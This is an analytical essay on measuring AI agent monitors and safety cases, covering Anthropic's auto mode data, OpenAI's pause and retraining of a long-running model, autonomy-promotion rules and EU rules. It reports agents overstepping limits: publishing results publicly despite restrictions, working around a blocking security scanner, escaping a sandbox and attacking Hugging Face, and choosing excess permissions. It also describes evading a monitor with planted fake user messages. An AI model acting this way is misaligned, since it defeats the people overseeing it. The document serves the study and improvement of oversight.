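Before that change, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe any harm was, from 0 for a fully reversible action in the local workspace, through 7 for production-level damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

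Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode. The table uses invented session counts to show why that matters.

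| | Manual approval | Auto mode, flagged equally often | Auto mode, flagged three times as often |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 24 | 72 |

If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often, auto mode would have more of these harmful sessions overall, despite its lower percentage. Such a difference is possible because a long session gives a safety system more to flag, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. A long session also gets more work done, though, so the harm per task could still be lower.

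Users also chose their own mode, and some leave auto mode for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches to checking each command by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Production-level harm is most likely in those sessions. Suppose that, in either mode, 10% of flagged sessions on production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions contain serious unrequested harm. If production work makes up 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto-mode sessions, the rate of such harm is 6.3% in the manual sessions and 2.4% in the auto-mode sessions, even though the mode makes no difference.

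The consent requirement matters less for the comparison, since it applied to both modes. But companies with very sensitive systems may be less willing to share their data, so the results may not extend to them.

Grading by a model adds errors, but these could create a gap between the modes only if the grader treated the modes differently, for example by judging an action more leniently after reading that the classifier had allowed it. If the grader instead wrongly found serious harm in 2% of harmless sessions in both modes and caught every real case, the true rates would be 4.4% and 0.4%, a larger ratio than the one reported. Anthropic doesn't report whether people checked the grades or how many sessions there were. Chance could plausibly explain the difference if there were 200 sessions in each mode, but it would be an unlikely explanation if there were 500.

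Despite these objections, if the grades are roughly right, serious unrequested harm happens in real sessions both with manual approval and in auto mode. The harm with manual approval would mean that the poor results of Anthropic's paid testers weren't purely a product of an artificial task. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show that a given user would suffer less harm after switching to it.

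The August change could provide better evidence. Users who had never chosen a mode moved to auto mode on the same date, whatever they were working on, while Enterprise customers did not. Anthropic could compare how the rate of serious harm changed in the two groups, counting all sessions, including those of users who switched back. New models would affect both groups at about the same time, so they would distort this comparison less than they would a before-and-after one.

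### Incidents as evidence

Anthropic also describes three incidents inside the company that auto mode stopped. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control.

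The incidents show that such dangers arise in ordinary work and that the classifier can recognise them. A miss rate can't be calculated from these incidents, because Anthropic selected them as successes and a missed action is recorded only if someone notices it.

Which failures get noticed depends on who is looking. In the system that Wu studied, people reading the finished product discovered about 70% of the failures that had raised no alarm, while thousands of automatic tests kept passing during most of them. The monitor could not have detected 16 of the 24 labelled incidents, because they left nothing in the text it reads. A team should therefore record, for each incident, whether the monitor received the action at all and what verdict it gave.

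A count of blocks is even weaker evidence. At Gusto, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial by auto mode, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic published in March, a session in which the classifier checked 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial, if false alarms were independent. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure, even if no agent there had attempted anything dangerous.

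### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

Incidents can also lead a company to withdraw a system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. After its usual pre-deployment tests, OpenAI gave the model to a limited group inside the company, under monitoring. The model then behaved in ways the tests hadn't revealed.

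In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model also had a benchmark's instructions to post results on GitHub, a public code-hosting site, and it published them there despite restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it continued and wrote in its comments that it was working around the scanner. A silent trial of that scanner would have recorded the first attempt but not the model's response to being blocked.

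OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can together lead to something nobody would approve. When the monitor detects a possible attempt by the model to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

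To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This evidence is thin. OpenAI doesn't report the number of cases, the miss rate or the false-alarm rate, though it acknowledges that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In this kind of replay, the model chooses its actions again, and OpenAI notes that it doesn't always repeat the earlier misbehaviour. When it doesn't, the run can't show whether the monitor would have caught the original action. The replays also don't show how the monitor handles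 new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI selected these cases from incidents it already knew about.

The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the misses rated low was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. Ratings used to judge a monitor should reflect the harm a command could have done, because the next one may not time out.

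The apparent lack of trouble in the weeks after access returned is encouraging, but it reflects the model's retraining as well as the monitor. Any circumvention that both the monitor and the users missed would also be absent from the record. The account is better evidence for starting with a limited group, since the restricted release let OpenAI find the problems and withdraw access before more people used the model.

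### Moving autonomy on field evidence

OpenAI's decisions to pause and restore access were one-off judgements. Some designs instead use a standing rule that changes an agent's autonomy as evidence from real work accumulates. In the Digital Apprentice, Weber and Taneja move an agent from observing to drafting in isolation, then to drafting for approval, and finally to acting alone. Their rule divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates:

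correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct / outputs in the window

An agent can be promoted only if the rate is lower than it was three windows before and no higher than a fixed ceiling, any quality score is a pass, and a person authorises the promotion. After an automatic demotion, the agent must meet all these conditions again.

Suppose a window contains 20 outputs, the ceiling on the correction rate is 5% and there is no quality score. A person corrected two outputs three windows ago, but nobody corrected any in the latest window. The agent qualifies, but 20 clean outputs are compatible with a true correction rate of up to 14%. The agent would need 59 clean outputs in a row to show that the rate is below 5%.

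An agent that never improves can also qualify by luck. If it needs correction on 10% of its outputs, twice the ceiling, it has a 27% chance of meeting both conditions on the correction rate at any one check. Checks begin after the fourth window, and by the end of the sixth the agent has a 61% chance of having qualified at least once. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, the chance of a window with no corrections rises from 12% to 36%.

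A clean observation window may also contain no difficult tasks, in which case the person who authorises the promotion could be relying on a record of easy work. If one task in 200 gives the agent an opportunity to do serious damage, a window of 20 tasks will include no such opportunity about 90% of the time.

The formula requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three windows ago, so an agent that never needs correction can never qualify. Requiring the rate to be no higher than before would solve this.

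Promotion can also weaken the evidence for demotion. At the highest level of autonomy, people intervene only in exceptional cases, so they correct fewer outputs and the correction rate may look best there, even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, September 2026) proposes four levels of autonomy for each skill: *shadow*, in which the agent drafts actions but never executes them; *assist*, in which a person approves each draft; *autonomous-sampled*, in which the agent acts and a person checks a sample; and *full*, in which people only audit afterwards. A sales agent could assess potential customers at the full level while its contract negotiations stay in shadow. At the autonomous-sampled level, if a person checks 5% of actions at random and recognises every mistake, the agent will make 20 mistakes on average by the time the person finds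 the first.

In this proposal, software may lower an agent's autonomy level after a severe regression, but only a person may raise it, and agents can't edit their own levels. The asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken demotion mostly wastes time, while a mistaken promotion can cause damage. Good results alone can't raise an agent's level, though the person who raises it may still rely on them. Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how results should otherwise affect the level. They suggest measuring success mainly by how long an agent takes to reach full autonomy, checked against regressions and rollbacks. This measure could encourage teams to promote agents early.

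Under the proposal, a department would also practise rolling the system back before the company extends it to a second department. In the drill, the team resets the skill to shadow, restores the previous version of the agents' shared files and returns to its old tools the same day. This is possible because the payment, customer and email systems remain the authoritative records throughout. The proposal is a position paper, and nobody has yet measured how well its levels or its drill work.

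## The evidence asked for before release

A clean trial period or a successful rollback drill is only one piece of evidence, and someone has to decide whether the evidence as a whole justifies a release. In other safety-critical industries, engineers make that decision with a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

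### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts with a claim, which must name the monitor's version, the work the agent will do and the amount of harm that is acceptable. Without those details, a claim such as "the monitor is safe" is too vague to test. An argument breaks the claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a flow chart in a format called goal structuring notation.

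*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends first dividing the system into subsystems. One of its examples of a subsystem is an agent combined with a classifier that monitors the agent's outputs. Developers then look for ways each subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome on its own, and after that for ways several could cause one together. For example, one agent might copy customer records into a shared folder and another might publish the folder. Each agent's monitor might detect nothing wrong with that agent's step.

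A safety case also has to list the doubts that could defeat it. An incident can contradict the claim, a labelling error can undermine the evidence, and correct evidence can still fail to support the claim. Zabolotnii cites a research deployment in which a monitor scored every tool call and held any call that scored 3 out of 10 or higher until a person decided. When the researchers planted a fake user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 runs scored below the threshold. Good results on a test set without such messages would be weak evidence that the monitor works on an agent that can receive them.

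The records behind a result also matter, because a pass rate alone doesn't show how well the test was documented. Solozobov calls a test result load-bearing only if its records are complete enough to reconstruct the decision that the claim depends on. Records from four sources looked alike, but Solozobov's completeness scores for them ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 on a scale from 0 to 1. None contained enough to replay the decision under different conditions.

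### A safety case for a coding agent's monitor

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to work without approval on ordinary repositories, with no access to production systems. The company claims that no more than 5% of the dangerous actions the agent attempts there will do damage. It needs five sub-claims to support this. The thresholds below are examples, and a real company would have to derive its own from the harm it can tolerate.

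| Sub-claim | Fitting evidence | Example threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Every consequential action reaches the monitor | Comparison of the monitor's log with the kernel's record, for every path the agent can take | At most 1% of dangerous actions bypass it |
| The monitor judges well enough | Held-out labelled actions from the same kind of work | It misses at most 3% of dangerous actions and blocks at most 0.5% of harmless ones |
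| It acts in time | Model check of the gate, then injected delays and crashes | At most 0.5% of dangerous actions take effect before the verdict |
| The fallback is safe | Restore drills, and planted errors for any human reviewers | At most 0.5% do damage after the monitor has stepped in |
| Changes trigger new tests | Fixed version numbers, a release log and a regression suite | No release without a full rerun, and none with a repeatable miss on a list of forbidden actions |

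A dangerous action can do damage only if at least one of the first four sub-claims fails for it. The overall rate is therefore at most the sum of the four limits:

1% + 3% + 0.5% + 0.5% = 5%

This holds even if the failures are correlated. The monitor-coverage gate described earlier could support the first sub-claim, but only for the steps in the record.

If testers use the zero-failure bound, they need 299 cases without a failure for the first limit, 99 for the miss rate, and 598 each for timing and the fallback. Requiring a system to pass all four tests doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad one. If the overall rate is above 5%, at least one limit is broken, and the system has at most a 5% chance of passing the test of that limit. However, the requirement makes good systems more likely to be rejected. A system with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 41% chance of passing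 all four, if the results are independent.

The miss rate gets 3%, the largest share of the 5%, because labelled dangerous actions are scarce, while a program can run hundreds of delay tests and restore drills overnight. That limit is still hard to meet. Auto mode missed about nine of Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, so it would have failed. A company whose monitor fails could add a proved rule for the worst actions, give the agent fewer permissions, or make a weaker claim.

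The test cases also need to be long enough. OpenAI recommends that an evaluation reflect the mix and length of runs in deployment.

The fallback limit is hard to meet if the fallback is manual approval. Yan's participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions that a model had sent to them. If reviewers approved dangerous actions at that rate, only about 1.1% of all dangerous actions could go to a person before the fallback reached its 0.5% limit, so most blocked actions would have to stay blocked.

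The fifth sub-claim covers changes to where the monitor is used as well as changes to its code. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. It says it used its earlier findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but its published figures cover only Claude Code. Under the example safety case, each new app would need its own evidence, since agents in that app may take actions that version control can't reverse.

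### How quickly a monitor has to act

OpenAI has published unusually specific response times. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A separate control halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own off-switch.

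In the worst case that meets all these targets, the activity continues for just over an hour. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the harm occurs. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. A response within an hour would have come well before the breach. But an agent that deletes 50 files a second, as in the earlier Simplex example, could delete about 180,000 in that time.

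Business Today also describes a live case from September. A model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The reviewer could investigate while the run continued, but the model had already reached the internet. A monitor that raises alarms after the action can support a claim that damage is limited, but not that a forbidden action never happens.

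### Binding duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or the safety of critical infrastructure. Ordinary coding work is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so many coding agents will fall outside these duties. For systems that are covered, four articles matter most here.

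| Article | What it requires | How it relates to a runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Providers identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, and test before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance | A limit on the miss rate would fit, but the article doesn't mention monitors or set a figure |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system and stop it safely | A monitor could help, but the duty concerns what people are able to do |
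| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The system performs consistently and withstands faults and attacks | The article names backup and fail-safe plans as possible means, which resemble a fallback |
| 72, monitoring after release | Providers collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | "Monitoring" here means following a product in use, not checking each action |

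Zabolotnii cites Article 72, in the last row, as a motivation for runtime assurance because it makes monitoring after release a continuing duty. A company could comply with the article without any component that blocks actions. A runtime monitor's log could supply some of the data, but the company would still need the plan and analysis that the article requires.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Until then, a company can use the articles to plan its tests, but it can't cite compliance with them as proof that a regulator has accepted its monitor.

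### Voluntary standards and advice

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 deals with runtime monitors most directly. It applies the Simplex arrangement to aircraft systems containing a function too complex for engineers to assure by conventional methods. Engineers concentrate their assurance effort on the monitor, switch and recovery function, which are simpler. ASTM standards are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them mandatory, and this one wasn't written for language-model agents. Developers could use the same structure for a coding agent, but it relies on a simple, verifiable monitor, and a classifier that reads English instructions is neither simple nor verifiable in that sense.

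UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. It is built around a safety case and doesn't prescribe one technology or a numerical pass mark. Companies that follow it are also expected to track indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the product is in use. For a coding agent, one indicator could be the miss rate in a weekly audit of allowed actions. If that rate rose above 3%, the company would have to reopen the example safety case.

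Governments have begun to write advice for AI agents. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's tools and access in advance, choosing the points at which a person must approve the agent's actions, and testing before deployment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Neither creates a legal duty to use a runtime monitor or to reach a particular miss rate.

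### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending safety cases to an earlier stage, training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

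The guidelines' three technical areas are training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. They ask for live monitoring with high recall (a low miss rate). *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that this refers to known kinds of misaligned behaviour. Priority alerts must have a response deadline, and the run must fail closed, pausing automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time. That protection may end once someone acknowledges the alert, which is not the same as investigating it, so a safety case would also need evidence about what staff do next.

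The proposal also includes safeguards for the evidence itself. Developers would store agents' records where nobody can alter them, for example in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide that reasoning from monitors. To address one of the earlier doubts about passed tests, they would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and block further progress if the rate crosses set thresholds.

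OpenAI also wants people to look for weaknesses in the argument. According to Bu, someone else writes a dissent report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan for pausing all affected runs. These are useful checks on overconfidence, although the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model.

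"High recall" needs a number and a named set of cases before anyone can say a monitor has fallen short of it. A monitor with high recall on known kinds of misbehaviour may still miss new ones. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside or outside the company. Even so, thezvi judges in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that fully implementing them would be far ahead of current practice, though perhaps still not enough.

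By November, OpenAI had extended the approach. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before external release. The evidence changes between stages. During training, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's behaviour. After deployment, when the model has wider access, alignment and the controls built into the system matter more.

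Outside assessors will examine part of the argument. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Apollo Research will test claims that resemble the sub-claims of a safety case, including that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

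Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become harder to monitor without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

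### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check a safety case only if developers publish the evidence behind it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by the end of 2025. For each agent, it has eight fields covering safety, evaluation and impact. Of these 240 entries, 135 (56%) had no public information.

| Disclosure | Agents (of 30) |
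|---|---:|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

A system card is a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks. Most developers that publish one describe the underlying model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. A model's card therefore provides little evidence about whether a monitor would catch the agent deleting a repository.

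Information about basic controls was also missing. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four agents that run autonomously. Some business platforms let users stop all their agents at once but not individually. That is a poor fallback for a safety case, because operators may hesitate to halt hundreds of working agents over one suspicious run.

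These figures measure what developers have disclosed, not what they have tested. Staufer and colleagues used public information and developers' corrections and ran no tests, so a developer may have good results that it hasn't published. Only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments from the developer. The index also predates auto mode and OpenAI's safety cases.

A field can contain information and still lack the evidence a safety case needs. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, and Anthropic has since published more about its monitor than most developers have about theirs. But outsiders still can't calculate the rate of harm per session from its comparison of flagged sessions.

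### The typical user, the careful expert and an absolute limit

The example safety case allows 5% of dangerous actions to do damage, but that number needs a justification. Developers and their critics disagree about what a monitor should have to outperform. The table applies three possible standards to a monitor that misses 110 of 1,000 dangerous actions, about the rate for auto mode in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. The last two limits are invented.

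| Standard | Misses allowed per 1,000 | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Typical user, like Anthropic's testers | 864 | Passes |
| Careful expert who misses 5% | 50 | Fails |
| Absolute limit of 1% | 10 | Fails |

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. The best argument for this standard is that it compares the options people really have. If a developer holds back a monitor because it falls short of an ideal reviewer, its users go on approving nearly everything or switch the checks off, and more harm occurs than with the imperfect monitor.

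However, the developer helps create this baseline. An interface that asks too many unclear questions makes users careless, which makes replacing it easier to justify. A comparison of miss rates also leaves out how much more an agent may do without interruptions. At the rates in the table, a monitored agent would have to attempt almost eight times as many equally serious dangerous actions before it did more damage overall. Anthropic reports about 25% more pull requests from teams and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, which is far below an eightfold increase, but pull requests are only a rough guide to how many risks an agent takes.

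The argument for holding a monitor to the standard of a careful expert is that an average improvement can make some people worse off. If an engineer who catches 95% of dangerous commands switches to this monitor, the number that get through rises from 50 to 110 per 1,000 dangerous commands. Such engineers are likely to work on the systems where mistakes do the most harm. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But nobody has measured how well careful experts do on live systems, so a developer can't yet show that its monitor meets this standard. Experts would also be too slow and expensive to review every routine command.

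Supporters of an absolute limit can point out that a customer whose data leaks gains nothing from knowing that a typical user would have leaked more. Comparing a monitor with people also doesn't limit the total number of dangerous actions it lets through. If a company's agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a day, the monitor in the table lets through 110 of them, even though it easily beats the typical user.

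Zabolotnii's argument against weighted scores also applies here. A car buyer can accept a small boot in return for a low price, because that trade-off is a matter of preference. In a safety decision, an average could let hundreds of blocked nuisances offset one leaked customer database, an exchange the company would never accept.

Auto mode already contains a rule of this kind. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But the rule only works when the classifier recognises the leak, and in Anthropic's March test it missed 5.7% of synthetic leaks. Testing can't demonstrate a low enough rate for harms that must almost never happen, so the company would have to remove the agent's access to the data or the network.

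A company can use different standards for different risks. It could compare the monitor with typical users for reversible edits in ordinary repositories and with careful experts for production changes, and set an absolute limit for leaks and other irreversible harm. It should assign these standards before testing, as Article 9 requires for metrics and thresholds, so that it can't choose the easiest one after seeing the results.

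The typical-user standard will also become harder to apply. Once a monitor is the default, fewer people will review commands by hand, and those who do may be unusually careful or out of practice. If developers compare each new monitor only with current users, the required level of safety could drift without anyone deciding to change it.
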